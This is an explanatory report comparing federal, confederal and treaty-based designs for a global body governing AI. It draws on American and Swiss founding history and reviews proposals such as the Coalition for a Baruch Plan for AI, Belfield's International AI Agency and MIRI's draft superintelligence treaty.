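# Federal-Style Designs for a Global Body Governing AI

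## What makes an international body federal in style?

A global AI body is an intergovernmental organisation that governs artificial intelligence. Researchers and officials have proposed dozens of them since the late 2010s, and some of the proposed bodies resemble federations such as the United States, Germany or Switzerland. These bodies would divide powers between a centre and its members, set conditions for countries to join, and have the centre approve each member's own system of AI regulation. Few of the people behind these proposals use the word "federal", and the most detailed plan for approving national regulators is modelled on aviation, shipping and finance. The comparison with federations is still useful because any global AI body would have to get independent governments, and the companies inside them, to follow common rules, and federations have long experience with that problem.

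### Why people propose a global body for AI

Many of the proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers who want to single out these models need some measure of scale. A common one is the amount of computation used in training, the process in which chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data. This is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at full speed. A regulator can work out this figure from the number of chips and the length of the run, before anyone has tested what the model can do. The measure is rough because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation.

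A company can train an AI model in one country, run it on computers in another and sell access over the internet almost anywhere. A government can ban the service at home, but it has little say over how a foreign company built and tested the model. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) bases its case for an international agency on this limited reach of national governments. It argues that national rules on cross-border problems tend to conflict, which causes difficulties for anyone subject to more than one set, and that each government has limited ability and willingness to control how its choices affect people abroad. It adds that countries and developers racing for technological superiority may cut corners on safety.

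This argument supports coordination more strongly than it supports a new organisation. Erdélyi and Goldsmith first proposed a new intergovernmental body, but by 2020 they were also open to using an existing one. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, also lists other routes. A large country can regulate its own market and let the effects spread abroad, or states can apply and adapt existing international law and agencies. The reviewers caution that recent trends have often favoured using existing norms and agencies over creating new ones.

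### Federations, confederations and treaty organisations

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), a federation divides power by territory between a common government and constituent units, such as American states or Swiss cantons. A constitution typically fixes the division, and neither level can change it alone. Both levels govern citizens directly, so a resident of Texas votes for both the state and federal governments and must obey the laws of both.

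A confederation has a weaker centre than a federation. Its decisions typically bind member governments but not their citizens, it exercises only the powers that members delegate to it, and it has no independent source of money. Members can often veto its decisions, and they may leave.

A treaty organisation is a body that states create by treaty, with only the powers the treaty gives it. Like a confederation, it normally binds only governments. The two differ mostly in scope. A confederation usually joins its members in a political union with a common defence or foreign policy, while a treaty organisation handles a stated task such as public health. The distinction is not sharp, because confederations are also often based on agreements for specific tasks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The European Union fits none of the three definitions neatly. Many scholars would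 count it as a confederation, yet it has several features of a federation, including laws that bind companies directly.

| Type | Whom the centre can bind | Where its powers come from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation | Member governments, firms and people | A constitution that neither level can change alone | United States since 1789 |
| Confederation | Member governments | Delegation by the members, who often keep a veto | United States, 1781–1789 |
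| Treaty organisation | Normally member governments | A treaty, for stated purposes | World Health Organization |

A federal body differs from a confederation or an ordinary treaty organisation mainly in whom it can bind. Suppose a global AI body decides that no company may release a frontier model without a safety test. A federal body would order companies to comply and penalise those that disobeyed. A confederation or treaty organisation would instruct its member governments, then wait for each of them to pass a law, fund a regulator and enforce the rule. A company in a country that did nothing would have no legal duty to test its models.

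### What happened under the Articles of Confederation

In the 1780s, the thirteen American states tried a central government that acted through the state governments. Congress agreed the Articles of Confederation in 1777, and they took effect in 1781, when Maryland became the last state to ratify. The powers of Congress appear considerable in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives. With narrow exceptions, Congress alone could decide on war and peace, send ambassadors and make treaties. It could also requisition money and a quota of soldiers from each state, and Article IX describes the requisitions for soldiers as binding. But the state legislatures raised the soldiers and levied the taxes. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Articles of Confederation* explains that Congress could not address its laws to individual citizens or enforce its decisions. *The Distribution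 of Congressional Spending During the American Revolution, 1775-1780* (Grubb, 2008) describes the same system before ratification as "basically voluntary".

In 1786 federal officials sent the state governors a circular, reproduced in the digital archive Documenting the American South, that put the requisitions since September 1782 at $11,977,062. By the end of June 1786 the states had paid about $3.45 million, or 29 per cent, roughly a fifth of it in paper certificates for interest on the federal debt and the rest in coin. The 29 per cent somewhat understates the share they paid, because the total appears to include a requisition that Congress made only in August 1786, for $3,777,062 according to its text in the same archive. Without that requisition, the states had paid about 42 per cent of $8.2 million.

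Even at 42 per cent, almost nothing remained for the country's debts. The officials calculated that between the end of 1783 and June 1786, the coin available to the treasury exceeded the cost of civil government by just $39,032. They warned the governors that the Confederacy "must inevitably be dissolved" unless the states found a better way to supply the treasury. Congress had already tried twice to fund itself with a 5 per cent duty on imports, but neither attempt won the approval of all thirteen states, which a national tax required (Larson 2015, *Debt and Democracy*).

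Requisitions of soldiers and supplies also fell short. Dougherty (2000), in *The History of State Compliance*, found that Congress always received less than it wanted, and that by the end of the war the states were more capable of raising money but less willing to hand it over, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. Dougherty and Cain (1997), in *Marginal cost sharing and the Articles of Confederation*, treat the shortfall as a problem of public goods, which, like common defence, benefit every state whether or not it has paid. In a hypothetical case where each dollar in the common treasury produces five dollars of benefit, spread evenly over thirteen states, a state gets back about 38 cents for each dollar it pays. Each state therefore gains by keeping its own dollar, even though all thirteen would be better off if they all paid.

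The states complied in part with Congress's requests. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) used data on troop requisitions to compare two explanations. Supporters of the later Constitution held that states contributed when the army was protecting their own interests, while its opponents held that states contributed out of duty to the Union. With one important caveat, the data fitted the supporters' account better. A centre that can bind only governments may therefore get real help from members whose interests match its own, but it has much less to rely on when they do not.

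### Hamilton's argument for binding people

Alexander Hamilton drew a general argument from this experience in *The Federalist 15*, published in December 1787 during the campaign to ratify the new Constitution. He wrote that the "great and radical vice" of the Confederation was that it legislated for states and not for the individuals in them. As a result, its resolutions were laws in theory but "mere recommendations" in practice.

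He argues that a law needs a penalty for disobedience, since otherwise it is only advice. Either courts or armed force can impose that penalty. Courts can deal with individuals, but they cannot make a whole state obey if it refuses. That leaves only force against a state, so every breach of the union's laws by a state would threaten a war. A union that wants to govern without wars must therefore extend its authority to individual citizens.

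Hamilton also explained why states would break the rules. People in a group feel less shame for a bad decision because they share the blame. Officials who hold power resent outside control over it. When a measure needs the help of thirteen governments, each judges it by local interests, often without knowing the wider reasons for it. He thought the decay would be gradual. Some states would fall behind, the others would ask why they should carry more than their share, and one after another they would withdraw support.

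Hamilton, writing as Publius, saw nothing absurd in a league of independent nations with precisely defined purposes and nothing left to later discretion, though he warned that such agreements depend on good faith and often break. By that standard, many modern treaty organisations are in an awkward position, because their members expect them to keep making new rules as circumstances change but rely on national governments to carry the rules out. A treaty on AI that settled every detail in advance would soon be out of date, because AI changes quickly.

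There are two reasons to be cautious about applying the argument to a global body. First, Hamilton considered only courts and armies, but a centre can also punish a government by withholding a benefit. The American states enjoyed the common defence whether they paid or not, whereas an AI body could let only approved countries trade freely in AI products or the chips that train them. This would give governments a reason to comply without any court or army. Second, opponents of the Constitution feared that a centre with direct power over citizens would gradually take over the states' powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records this worry alongside Hamilton's case. Governments could well feel the same if asked to let an international agency give orders to their leading technology companies.

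### Dividing the powers

Whomever the centre can bind, its founders must also settle what it may decide. Lawyers usually sort powers into three groups.

- **Exclusive powers** belong to one level alone. Under the Articles of Confederation, for example, only Congress could make a treaty of alliance with a foreign country, and a state could do so only with its consent.
- **Shared powers** are open to both levels. The EU and its member states both make law on the environment, transport and energy, which appear on the list of shared areas in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*.
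- **Residual powers** are whatever the founding document does not assign. In the EU they stay with the member states under Article 5 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, so a national government needs no permission from the treaties to act on a subject they leave out.

When central and member governments share power, their laws can conflict, and federations commonly resolve this by making central law supreme. Article VI of the US Constitution, reprinted in the GPO's *Prior Debts, National Supremacy, and Oaths of Office* (2017), requires judges in every state to follow valid federal law even where state law contradicts it. If Congress validly banned a product that a state allowed, a state judge would have to apply the ban. But conflicting state law gives way only when Congress acts within its powers, as Justia's *The Operation of the Supremacy Clause* explains, so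 the list of powers matters as much as the rule of priority.

Under the principle of subsidiarity, the centre uses a power it shares with the members only where they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Air pollution that drifts over several countries is a good candidate for central action, for example, while noise from bars in one city is not. In the EU, the principle applies outside the Union's exclusive powers, and the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* explains that the "scale and effects" of a proposed action can justify moving it to the Union. The test leaves a lot open, including which aims count and who decides whether the members have fallen short. Applied to AI, it could support central rules for a frontier model sold worldwide and leave a school's use of a chatbot to national or local authorities.

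### Five questions for any design

Five questions bring out how federal a proposed body is. The Articles of Confederation give a set of answers to compare with.

1. **Whom does it bind?** The Articles bound the state governments, and Congress had no means of compelling them.
2. **Which powers does it hold?** Congress held war, diplomacy and a few other subjects. Under Article II the states kept everything that the Articles did not expressly delegate, and they kept the power to tax.
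3. **How do members join and leave?** Canada could join simply by accepting the terms, while any other colony needed the agreement of nine states. The founders called their union "perpetual" and set out no procedure for leaving it.
4. **Who approves members' own regulation?** Congress had no general power to review state laws. Some AI proposals go further than the Articles here, through jurisdictional certification, in which an international body finds that a country's own rules and regulators meet an agreed standard.
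5. **How are votes shared?** Each state had one vote, so Delaware counted for as much as Virginia, and the largest decisions, such as going to war or borrowing money, needed nine of the thirteen. The alternative is weighted voting, which gives members different numbers of votes, for example according to their population or their financial contribution.

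## Who has proposed a federal body for AI, and how would it be founded?

Few people who propose a global AI body call it federal. Most of them start from an existing international organisation rather than a federation. In the literature covered by *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the favourite model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Other authors borrow from the UN's civil aviation agency, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the physics laboratory CERN or the bodies that set financial standards.

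The main exception is Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist and entrepreneur who heads the Trustless Computing Association, a small non-profit in Geneva. He announced the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative in March 2023, and in 2024 he carried its aims into the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, an alliance of NGOs. The name recalls a 1946 US proposal to place nuclear technology under international control. Guerreschi (2025) argued in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* that managing the dangers of AI requires a new "global, federal intergovernmental organization".

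Guerreschi wants a constituent assembly, which would meet to write a charter, to found the federal body for AI. He held this view long before the current interest in AI. In *A UN-blessed but democratic world constituent assembly?*, Guerreschi (2007) put a general version of the idea to a congress of the World Federalist Movement, an NGO that campaigns for stronger world institutions, and by his account the congress approved it.

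### What the organisation would do

Guerreschi outlined the design in spring 2024, in the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*. The organisation would hold only the powers that states, communities and citizens cannot reliably exercise themselves, a strict form of subsidiarity. A longer description from the Initiative divides the work among three agencies.

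An AI Safety Agency would set worldwide standards and enforce a ban on dangerous AI, covering research, training and use. A Global Public Benefit AI Lab, owned jointly by governments and companies, would try to match or surpass the world's best developers and pay dividends to member states and their citizens. An IT Security Agency would develop and certify secure systems for diplomatic communications and for controlling frontier AI.

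The initiative estimated that the lab would cost more than $15 billion. Most of the money would come from project finance, in which investors lend against a project's future income, and participating states and firms would also contribute by paying for products in advance. The estimate soon grew to several hundred billion dollars in Guerreschi's *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, a funding appeal from around the end of 2024.

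One of the organisation's first tasks would be to define "safe AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The definition would be measurable, and the organisation would update it regularly. It would set the maximum risk of catastrophe that members are willing to accept, since Guerreschi thinks that proof of perfect safety may be impossible or may require giving up too many benefits. Within that limit, each state, community and citizen would decide how to use AI.

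The definition therefore determines how power is divided between the centre and its members. A stricter definition would bring more models under central control without any change to the charter. The organisation could also decide to take exclusive control of the few most capable systems. To guard against overreach, Guerreschi proposes constitutional checks and balances and a duty to hold a new constitutional convention at regular intervals.

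The submission leaves open whether the AI Safety Agency would give orders to companies directly or through their governments. If it had to go through governments, the organisation would have the weakness that Hamilton saw in the Articles of Confederation, even if its charter called it federal.

### The founding method

Guerreschi argues that treaties on climate change and nuclear weapons have a poor record because of the way governments negotiate them. When every state must agree, one powerful state can block or weaken the text. He would instead use a constitutional convention, like the one that produced the US Constitution in 1787. In *Towards an Open Transnational Constitutional Convention for AI and Digital Communications* (2023), he credits Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with suggesting the same precedent for AI in March 2023.

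The steps come from several of his texts, which differ a little in their numbers.

1. About seven governments from different parts of the world agree on the assembly's mandate and on rules for electing it.
2. They recruit others. Once more than fifty states have joined, with at least half of the world's population and half of its GDP, they set a date for the assembly.
3. The assembly drafts the charter and decides by majority or supermajority. Votes depend mainly on population and GDP, though the weight of GDP falls to zero as literacy and internet access spread. Citizens directly elect 20 per cent of the delegates, and a lottery picks another 5 per cent.
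4. The charter becomes binding when 65 per cent of the participating states have ratified it.

The last figure comes from Guerreschi and Savio's *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention lead to the governance that AI needs*. They present it as the American rule, but that rule required nine states of thirteen, or 69 per cent. If fifty states took part, 33 ratifications would be enough, with the other 17 states still undecided or opposed. Guerreschi and Savio do not settle whether the charter would also bind those 17.

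The second step may be the hardest. The United States and China together produce a little over 40 per cent of the world's output at market exchange rates. Without them, countries that produce about seven-eighths of the remaining output would have to sign up before the assembly could meet, and that would include nearly every other large economy.

The two powers could join at any stage, and Guerreschi would give them extra voting weight to reflect their strength in AI. But if only one joined, its participation would be suspended until the other joined too. This would stop the organisation from becoming one rival's alliance against the other, but it would also let either country keep the other out by staying away.

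### What happened at Annapolis and Philadelphia

Guerreschi writes that two American states called three others to Annapolis in 1786, and that together they designed the convention that met in Philadelphia the next year. The delegates' own report, in Teaching American History's *Annapolis Convention Resolution*, describes something closer to a failed meeting. Nine states had appointed delegates to discuss trade, but only twelve men from five states came. They decided they could not go ahead with "so partial and defective a representation" and proposed that all the states meet in Philadelphia with a wider agenda.

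They also expected the legislature of every state to confirm whatever that meeting produced. Lawson recounts in *From Annapolis to Philadelphia (1786–1787)* that Congress then limited the Philadelphia convention to the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles of Confederation. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution and replaced the unanimity rule with a requirement that nine of the thirteen states approve.

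Guerreschi's method depends on that switch because it removed the veto. But the delegates could make the switch only by going well beyond their instructions. A government invited to an AI assembly today would know this history, and might refuse to send delegates or send them with orders to walk out if the assembly changed the rules.

Payne's *Rogue Island* describes how Rhode Island stayed away from the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia and how its legislature then rejected eleven attempts to ratify the Constitution. The new government began work without the state in 1789. For a time, Congress spared Rhode Island's merchants the import taxes that foreign merchants would pay. In May 1790, the Senate lost patience and passed a bill to ban trade with Rhode Island. Eleven days later, a state convention ratified the Constitution by 34 votes to 32.

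### The Swiss founding of 1848

Guerreschi also cites Switzerland, where abandoning the unanimity rule was more violent. Under an 1815 pact, the cantons kept almost all powers except foreign policy and parts of the military. According to the Swiss government's *On the way to becoming a federal state (1815-1848)*, an attempt to revise the pact in 1832 and 1833 failed because every canton had to agree. Liberal cantons wanted a national government with real powers, and conservative ones, most of them Catholic, did not.

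Seven conservative Swiss cantons formed a defensive alliance, the Sonderbund, in 1845. Two years later a majority of twelve liberal cantons declared it illegal and defeated it in a short war that killed about a hundred people. The winners then finished a federal constitution, which 15½ cantons accepted and 6½ rejected (some cantons counted as halves). Most of the Sonderbund cantons voted no. The cantons' existing pact still required unanimity, so the Swiss government, in its own history, calls the majority decision a "revolutionary act".

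The cantons that lost the vote on the constitution "were all forced to adopt it", according to Longchamp's *The Swiss constitution*, which adds that none of this would have happened without the civil war. The Swiss Federal Archives' *The Swiss state and its citizens after 1848* notes that the defeated cantons at first tried to resist. The drafting took less than fifty days, a speed that would appeal to anyone who wants to govern AI soon, but it went quickly because the main opponents had just lost a war.

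### Can the method cope with today's holdouts?

Governments that met to regulate AI would have much weaker ties than the thirteen American states had before 1787 or the Swiss cantons had before 1848. Both countries already had a common assembly and a large group that wanted a single nation. The Americans had also recently won a war together and mostly shared a language, though the Swiss case suggests that language matters least, since the cantons spoke German, French and Italian. The closest thing today's governments have to a common assembly is the United Nations, where any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a binding resolution. Guerreschi would therefore start outside the UN and later ask the General Assembly to accept the new organisation as part of the UN system.

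A bigger problem for the analogy is that the holdouts from an AI charter could include the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based. Rhode Island was a small state whose merchants needed to trade with its neighbours, so the threat of losing that trade worked, and the Sonderbund had been beaten in battle. If fifty smaller countries cut off trade in AI with the United States, its companies would lose customers, but those countries could be hurt more because they would lose access to many of the best models.

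The United States and China both seem to have alternatives to a federal body. Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes American policy as a pursuit of "unchallenged global dominance" in AI. China and 28 other countries founded their own AI body in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*.

Guerreschi answers this objection in the fact sheet of the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, where he argues that smaller states would have good reasons to join before the superpowers did. They would gain a share in an advanced lab, more control over their own digital systems and more bargaining power. Early members would also get temporary economic and political advantages. He and Savio add that the organisation would be useful even if the superpowers never joined, because it would give its members more leverage over them on trade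 and safety rules.

These benefits depend heavily on the lab, which would need a great deal of money, chips and skilled people to compete at the frontier. Guerreschi accepts that members would still rely on outside suppliers, but he wants a "mutual dependency" in which the superpowers also need things that members make or control. That could work for a group that included, say, the makers of essential chip equipment, but seven states chosen mainly for their diversity might have little that the superpowers need.

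Guerreschi (2024), in *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, said that the approval of each great power should be the end goal of the process, not its starting point. His example was the International Criminal Court. The World Federalist Movement and small states such as Trinidad and Tobago began the campaign for the court. By his count, the campaign drew in 1,600 NGOs and ended with 124 member states.

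The court shows that small states can found a serious institution without the great powers, but also that the great powers may never join, since the United States, China and Russia remain outside. A criminal court can still try cases from the countries that have joined, but a worldwide ban on dangerous AI would fail if the countries most able to build it stayed out. Guerreschi concedes in the same speech that the safety goals require all or nearly all of the most powerful nations to take part.

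### The turn towards Washington and Beijing

The coalition has since changed its strategy. In January 2025 Guerreschi wrote that the world could not rely on China and the United States to define the treaty, "even in the best case scenario". He argued that other states would refuse to obey strict bans unless they had helped write them. By the end of that year he reported a "major strategic pivot" from recruiting many states to persuading people close to President Trump.

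Guerreschi explains the change in *Persuading Trump of a proper US-China-led AI treaty*. He writes that even a perfect treaty with a hundred signatories would not matter unless the United States and China also signed. He doubts that either Xi Jinping or Trump would accept a treaty led by others, and he thinks time is short. Because Xi has repeatedly called for global AI governance, Guerreschi sees Trump as the person to convince. The coalition has written a memo of more than 350 pages with profiles of people who might influence Trump, including Vice President JD Vance, Altman and Pope Leo XIV.

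The new approach takes account of the holdout problem, but it gives up much of the founding method. Two governments would lead the treaty, and the rest would have far less say than in an assembly they had convened themselves, so Guerreschi's own earlier objection applies again. He still says that a good treaty must reduce the concentration of power, and that the memo explains how the treaty-making process could do this. In the post, he no longer describes the result as a federal organisation.

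Readers of the post questioned the strategy. One argued that a record of rejecting treaties makes further rejection more likely, and that low approval ratings would not make Trump support cooperation. Guerreschi replied that the low ratings would make Trump more open to trusted people who brought a good plan. Another reader liked the idea but asked whether a group with few connections could persuade powerful people. Guerreschi pointed to a tour of the United States in October 2025, on which he made more than 85 contacts, including 23 officials at AI companies. The tour is evidence that people would meet him, but it gives little indication of whether any of them would press Trump for a treaty.

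Others have called for a deal between Presidents Trump and Xi. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged them to agree one during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Their meeting in Beijing that May had already touched on AI, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) is hopeful about the result. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) is more sceptical. It notes that the first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. Carnegie also advises Washington to reject any bargain that trades advanced chips for promises on safety, which would rule out one of the more obvious things the United States could offer.

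### How much support the coalition has

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has little money and no declared government members. In 2024 Guerreschi reported meetings with the UN missions of four African and South American states, and a letter of interest from a large regional organisation. He hoped that three to seven states would have joined by December 2024 and at least fifteen by November 2025. The first summit slipped three times, from June 2024 to the spring of 2025. In autumn 2026 the coalition's fundraising page lists ten NGOs as members and mentions no member state, so the first step of the founding method appears not to have happened.

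The same page lists the coalition's total funding so far as $70,000, plus about 2,000 hours of unpaid work. In a mid-2026 update, Guerreschi reported news of a further $45,000 grant. The coalition spends about $7,500 a month and has one full-time director, a part-time operations chief and no office. It held its first round table in Washington in September 2026, then replaced the format with private consultations on a treaty. It claims "working channels" to four of the twelve people it most wants to reach.

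It sometimes appears to have more supporters than it does because well-known people have spoken favourably of the 1946 plan, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Guerreschi makes clear that they are not members. Interest in the nuclear precedent also does not imply support for a federal organisation or a constituent assembly.

### What the World Federalist Movement asks for

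The World Federalist Movement, founded in 1947, has a working group on AI that asks for something more conventional than a federal body. In a submission to the UN before the 2024 Summit of the Future, the movement proposed a world conference on AI governance in 2025, open to governments and others. States would then appoint negotiators for a UN Framework Convention on AI, which would draw on the treaties on climate change and the law of the sea.

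A framework convention usually sets out general aims and creates regular meetings where governments can later negotiate more detailed duties. In the terms of federal theory, the submission would create a treaty organisation. It does not ask for a constituent assembly, a shared lab or a central agency with power over companies.

The World Federalist Movement's general aims are more ambitious. In *Transnational Working Group on the Global Governance of AI*, it says it wants world institutions with legal and political authority over problems that only global action can solve, while states keep their sovereignty in internal matters. Guerreschi has a similar division of powers in mind. Robert Whitfield, the working group's chair, also starts from global problems such as climate change and nuclear power when he introduces the group's work in *Engaging with AI Global Governance*. The working group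 and Guerreschi disagree mainly about how to begin. The group would ask existing governments to negotiate within the UN, while Guerreschi originally wanted to go around the great powers' vetoes.

The two camps overlap in practice. The working group belongs to Guerreschi's coalition, and Whitfield had given it 60 hours of work and $600 by the time of the funding appeal. He also chairs the One World Trust, a British charity that works with the group. The trust now treats a Baruch Plan for AI as one of several proposals whose supporters should work together.

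The working group has better access to official negotiations than the coalition. According to the One World Trust's *AI Global Governance*, the working group has had observer status at the Council of Europe's committee on AI since January 2023, when the committee was preparing the first binding international treaty on AI. It has also advised the UN. But its submission names no government as a sponsor of the proposed convention. The 2024 summit approved plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, a process the One World Trust considers "far too slow". Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Secretary-General was still pressing governments to put basic protections in place.

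## Which powers would the global body hold, and which would countries keep?

Seven powers recur in proposals for a global AI body: setting standards, licensing AI models and the firms that build them, tracking chips, inspecting data centres, running joint research, sharing the benefits of AI, and punishing breaches. Some designs would leave nearly all these powers with national governments, while others would let an international body forbid a company from training a model.

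### A map of the powers

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on what an international body might do, lists eight functions. Four spread knowledge and technology: supporting safety research, building expert agreement on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper treats licensing as a kind of monitoring. It doesn't list punishment as a separate function, but it suggests that countries could deny computing resources to outsiders or refuse to import their AI.

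The functions the global body needs depend on its aim. Ho and colleagues think shared standards and help with applying them would be enough if governments only want compatible regulations. Monitoring and control of inputs matter most if governments fear a dangerous race with their rivals.

Monitoring can be more or less intrusive. Countries can report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. An international body can check each country's regulations, as happens in aviation. It can also send inspectors into data centres, much as the IAEA uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

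### Designs that leave most powers with countries

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a policy paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, proposes a three-layer system. A binding treaty would cover only loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Governments and companies would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods, incident reports and documentation. Countries would keep control of everything else, including content rules, data policy and industrial strategy. Stauffacher calls this national variety "closer to federalism" than to fragmentation, because it shows which approaches work.

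His model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators agreed extra rules for the few banks big enough to bring down others around the world if they collapsed, and each country went on regulating its other banks as it saw fit. The comparison supports a narrow scope better than it supports a binding treaty, because the Basel Committee, which wrote many of the bank standards, cannot make law and relies on national regulators to apply them.

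Stauffacher's proposed treaty would apply to models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also show abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold regularly. Nobody can demonstrate a model's abilities before it exists, so the treaty could control the release of a dangerous model more easily than its training. Stauffacher also assigns nobody to inspect data centres or punish countries that break the treaty.

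In return for accepting the treaty, poorer countries would get access to AI through regional computing centres and publicly funded open models that anyone can adapt. Stauffacher believes most countries will reject binding rules without this bargain. He warns that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty included a similar promise to share peaceful technology, and that many developing countries think its sponsors have not kept it.

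*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an agency with more to do but leaves most decisions about companies to national regulators. Each government would require its companies to report large training runs, assess the risks beforehand and, at a later stage, wait for permission to begin. An International AI Agency would turn the best national practice into common standards, check that countries and companies followed them, and help spread the benefits. It would begin by comparing published documents, and later monitor chips remotely and perhaps inspect the largest data centres.

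National regulators, rather than the agency, would punish companies, and the members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would punish governments. Those members, including the countries that make advanced chips, would stop exporting large quantities of them to any country that did not meet the agency's standards. One to three companies control each of many steps in the supply chain, so a few governments could enforce the agreement. Chips also go out of date so fast that a country could not stockpile them and then ignore the rules. Belfield thus proposes export limits as an alternative to courts and armies, which Hamilton thought were the only ways to enforce a law.

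Belfield originally paired the agency with a "CERN for AI", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI*, a grant programme that funded his work. This single laboratory would have trained frontier models and shared them under the agency's supervision. In the finished paper he replaced it with a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The closest precedent he gives is the F-35 fighter jet programme. He considers a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable", and he expects the agency would probably exclude China too. An agency of allies would be easier to found, but it could not inspect Chinese data centres. Its members could only withhold chips from China, which is developing its own chip industry.

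### Designs that give most powers to the centre

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) gives nearly all seven powers to one organisation under the United Nations. It would ban unauthorised work on AGI, license large computing facilities and coordinate an international AGI programme. The Future of Life Institute, which also funded this proposal, mentions OpenAI and Google's DeepMind as projects the programme might absorb.

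An assembly of governments, companies and civil society groups would set the organisation's direction, and a smaller Executive Council would enforce its rules. Inspectors would visit high-risk sites every quarter and others once a year, and three in ten inspections would be unannounced. For the worst breaches, such as unauthorised AGI development, the organisation would cut off the developer's computing power and impose fines, and criminal prosecution would also be possible. In an emergency, the Council's chair and two deputies could order the shutdown of an AI system, and the full Council would review the order within 48 hours.

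Christoph would let the global body fine companies and switch off their computers, much as a federal government might, but he also expects member states to enforce its mandates at home. Against a defiant government, he relies on trade restrictions and on the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves.

Christoph's threshold would also cover far more than AGI. The organisation would monitor any training run above 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP (one petaflop-day is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day). Belfield estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 200 times the threshold, to train GPT-4, a 2023 model that was well short of AGI.

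The strictest of the four designs is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Its draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues fear that such a system would cause human extinction, and they think the halt might have to last for decades.

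The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered and monitored data centre. The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and more efficient training methods. If past trends continue, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability will fall by two-thirds each year, so a limit on computation alone would soon stop working.

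An Executive Council would govern the treaty by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. A technical body would do the daily work, such as tracking chips and listing permitted training methods, and either Council member could veto its decisions. Other countries would pass laws to carry out the rules. They could suggest amendments, but the Council could amend the treaty, and so change the division of powers, without their consent. In a federation, neither level of government can make that change alone.

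The draft centralizes inspection and punishment less than other powers. Inspecting the site of a suspected secret project requires the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its own spies and satellites. The Council could require a country that broke the rules to give up its AI hardware, and could call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a country or group that was trying to build superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, and the Council would review them for compliance with the treaty. Scher and colleagues therefore accept a system Hamilton warned against, in which the final penalty for a disobedient state is force.

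### One training run under three designs

Suppose a Canadian company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The run would take 100 days on about 35,000 chips running at full speed, if each chip performs 10^15 operations a second. Canada belongs to the international body in each case.

**Belfield's agency.** Once the system is mature, the company sends a risk assessment to the Canadian regulator, which approves or refuses the training run. During training, auditors study usage reports from the data centre, and the International AI Agency checks remotely that the chips are doing what the company declared. Canada's AI safety institute then tests the model, and the regulator decides whether the company may release it. If the company hides part of the run, the regulator stops it and imposes sanctions. If the regulator ignores the violation, the agency can find Canada non-compliant, and other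 countries then stop selling it advanced chips. The company might eventually no longer be able to train models alone, because the last stages of Belfield's plan merge the remaining frontier projects into the allied partnership.

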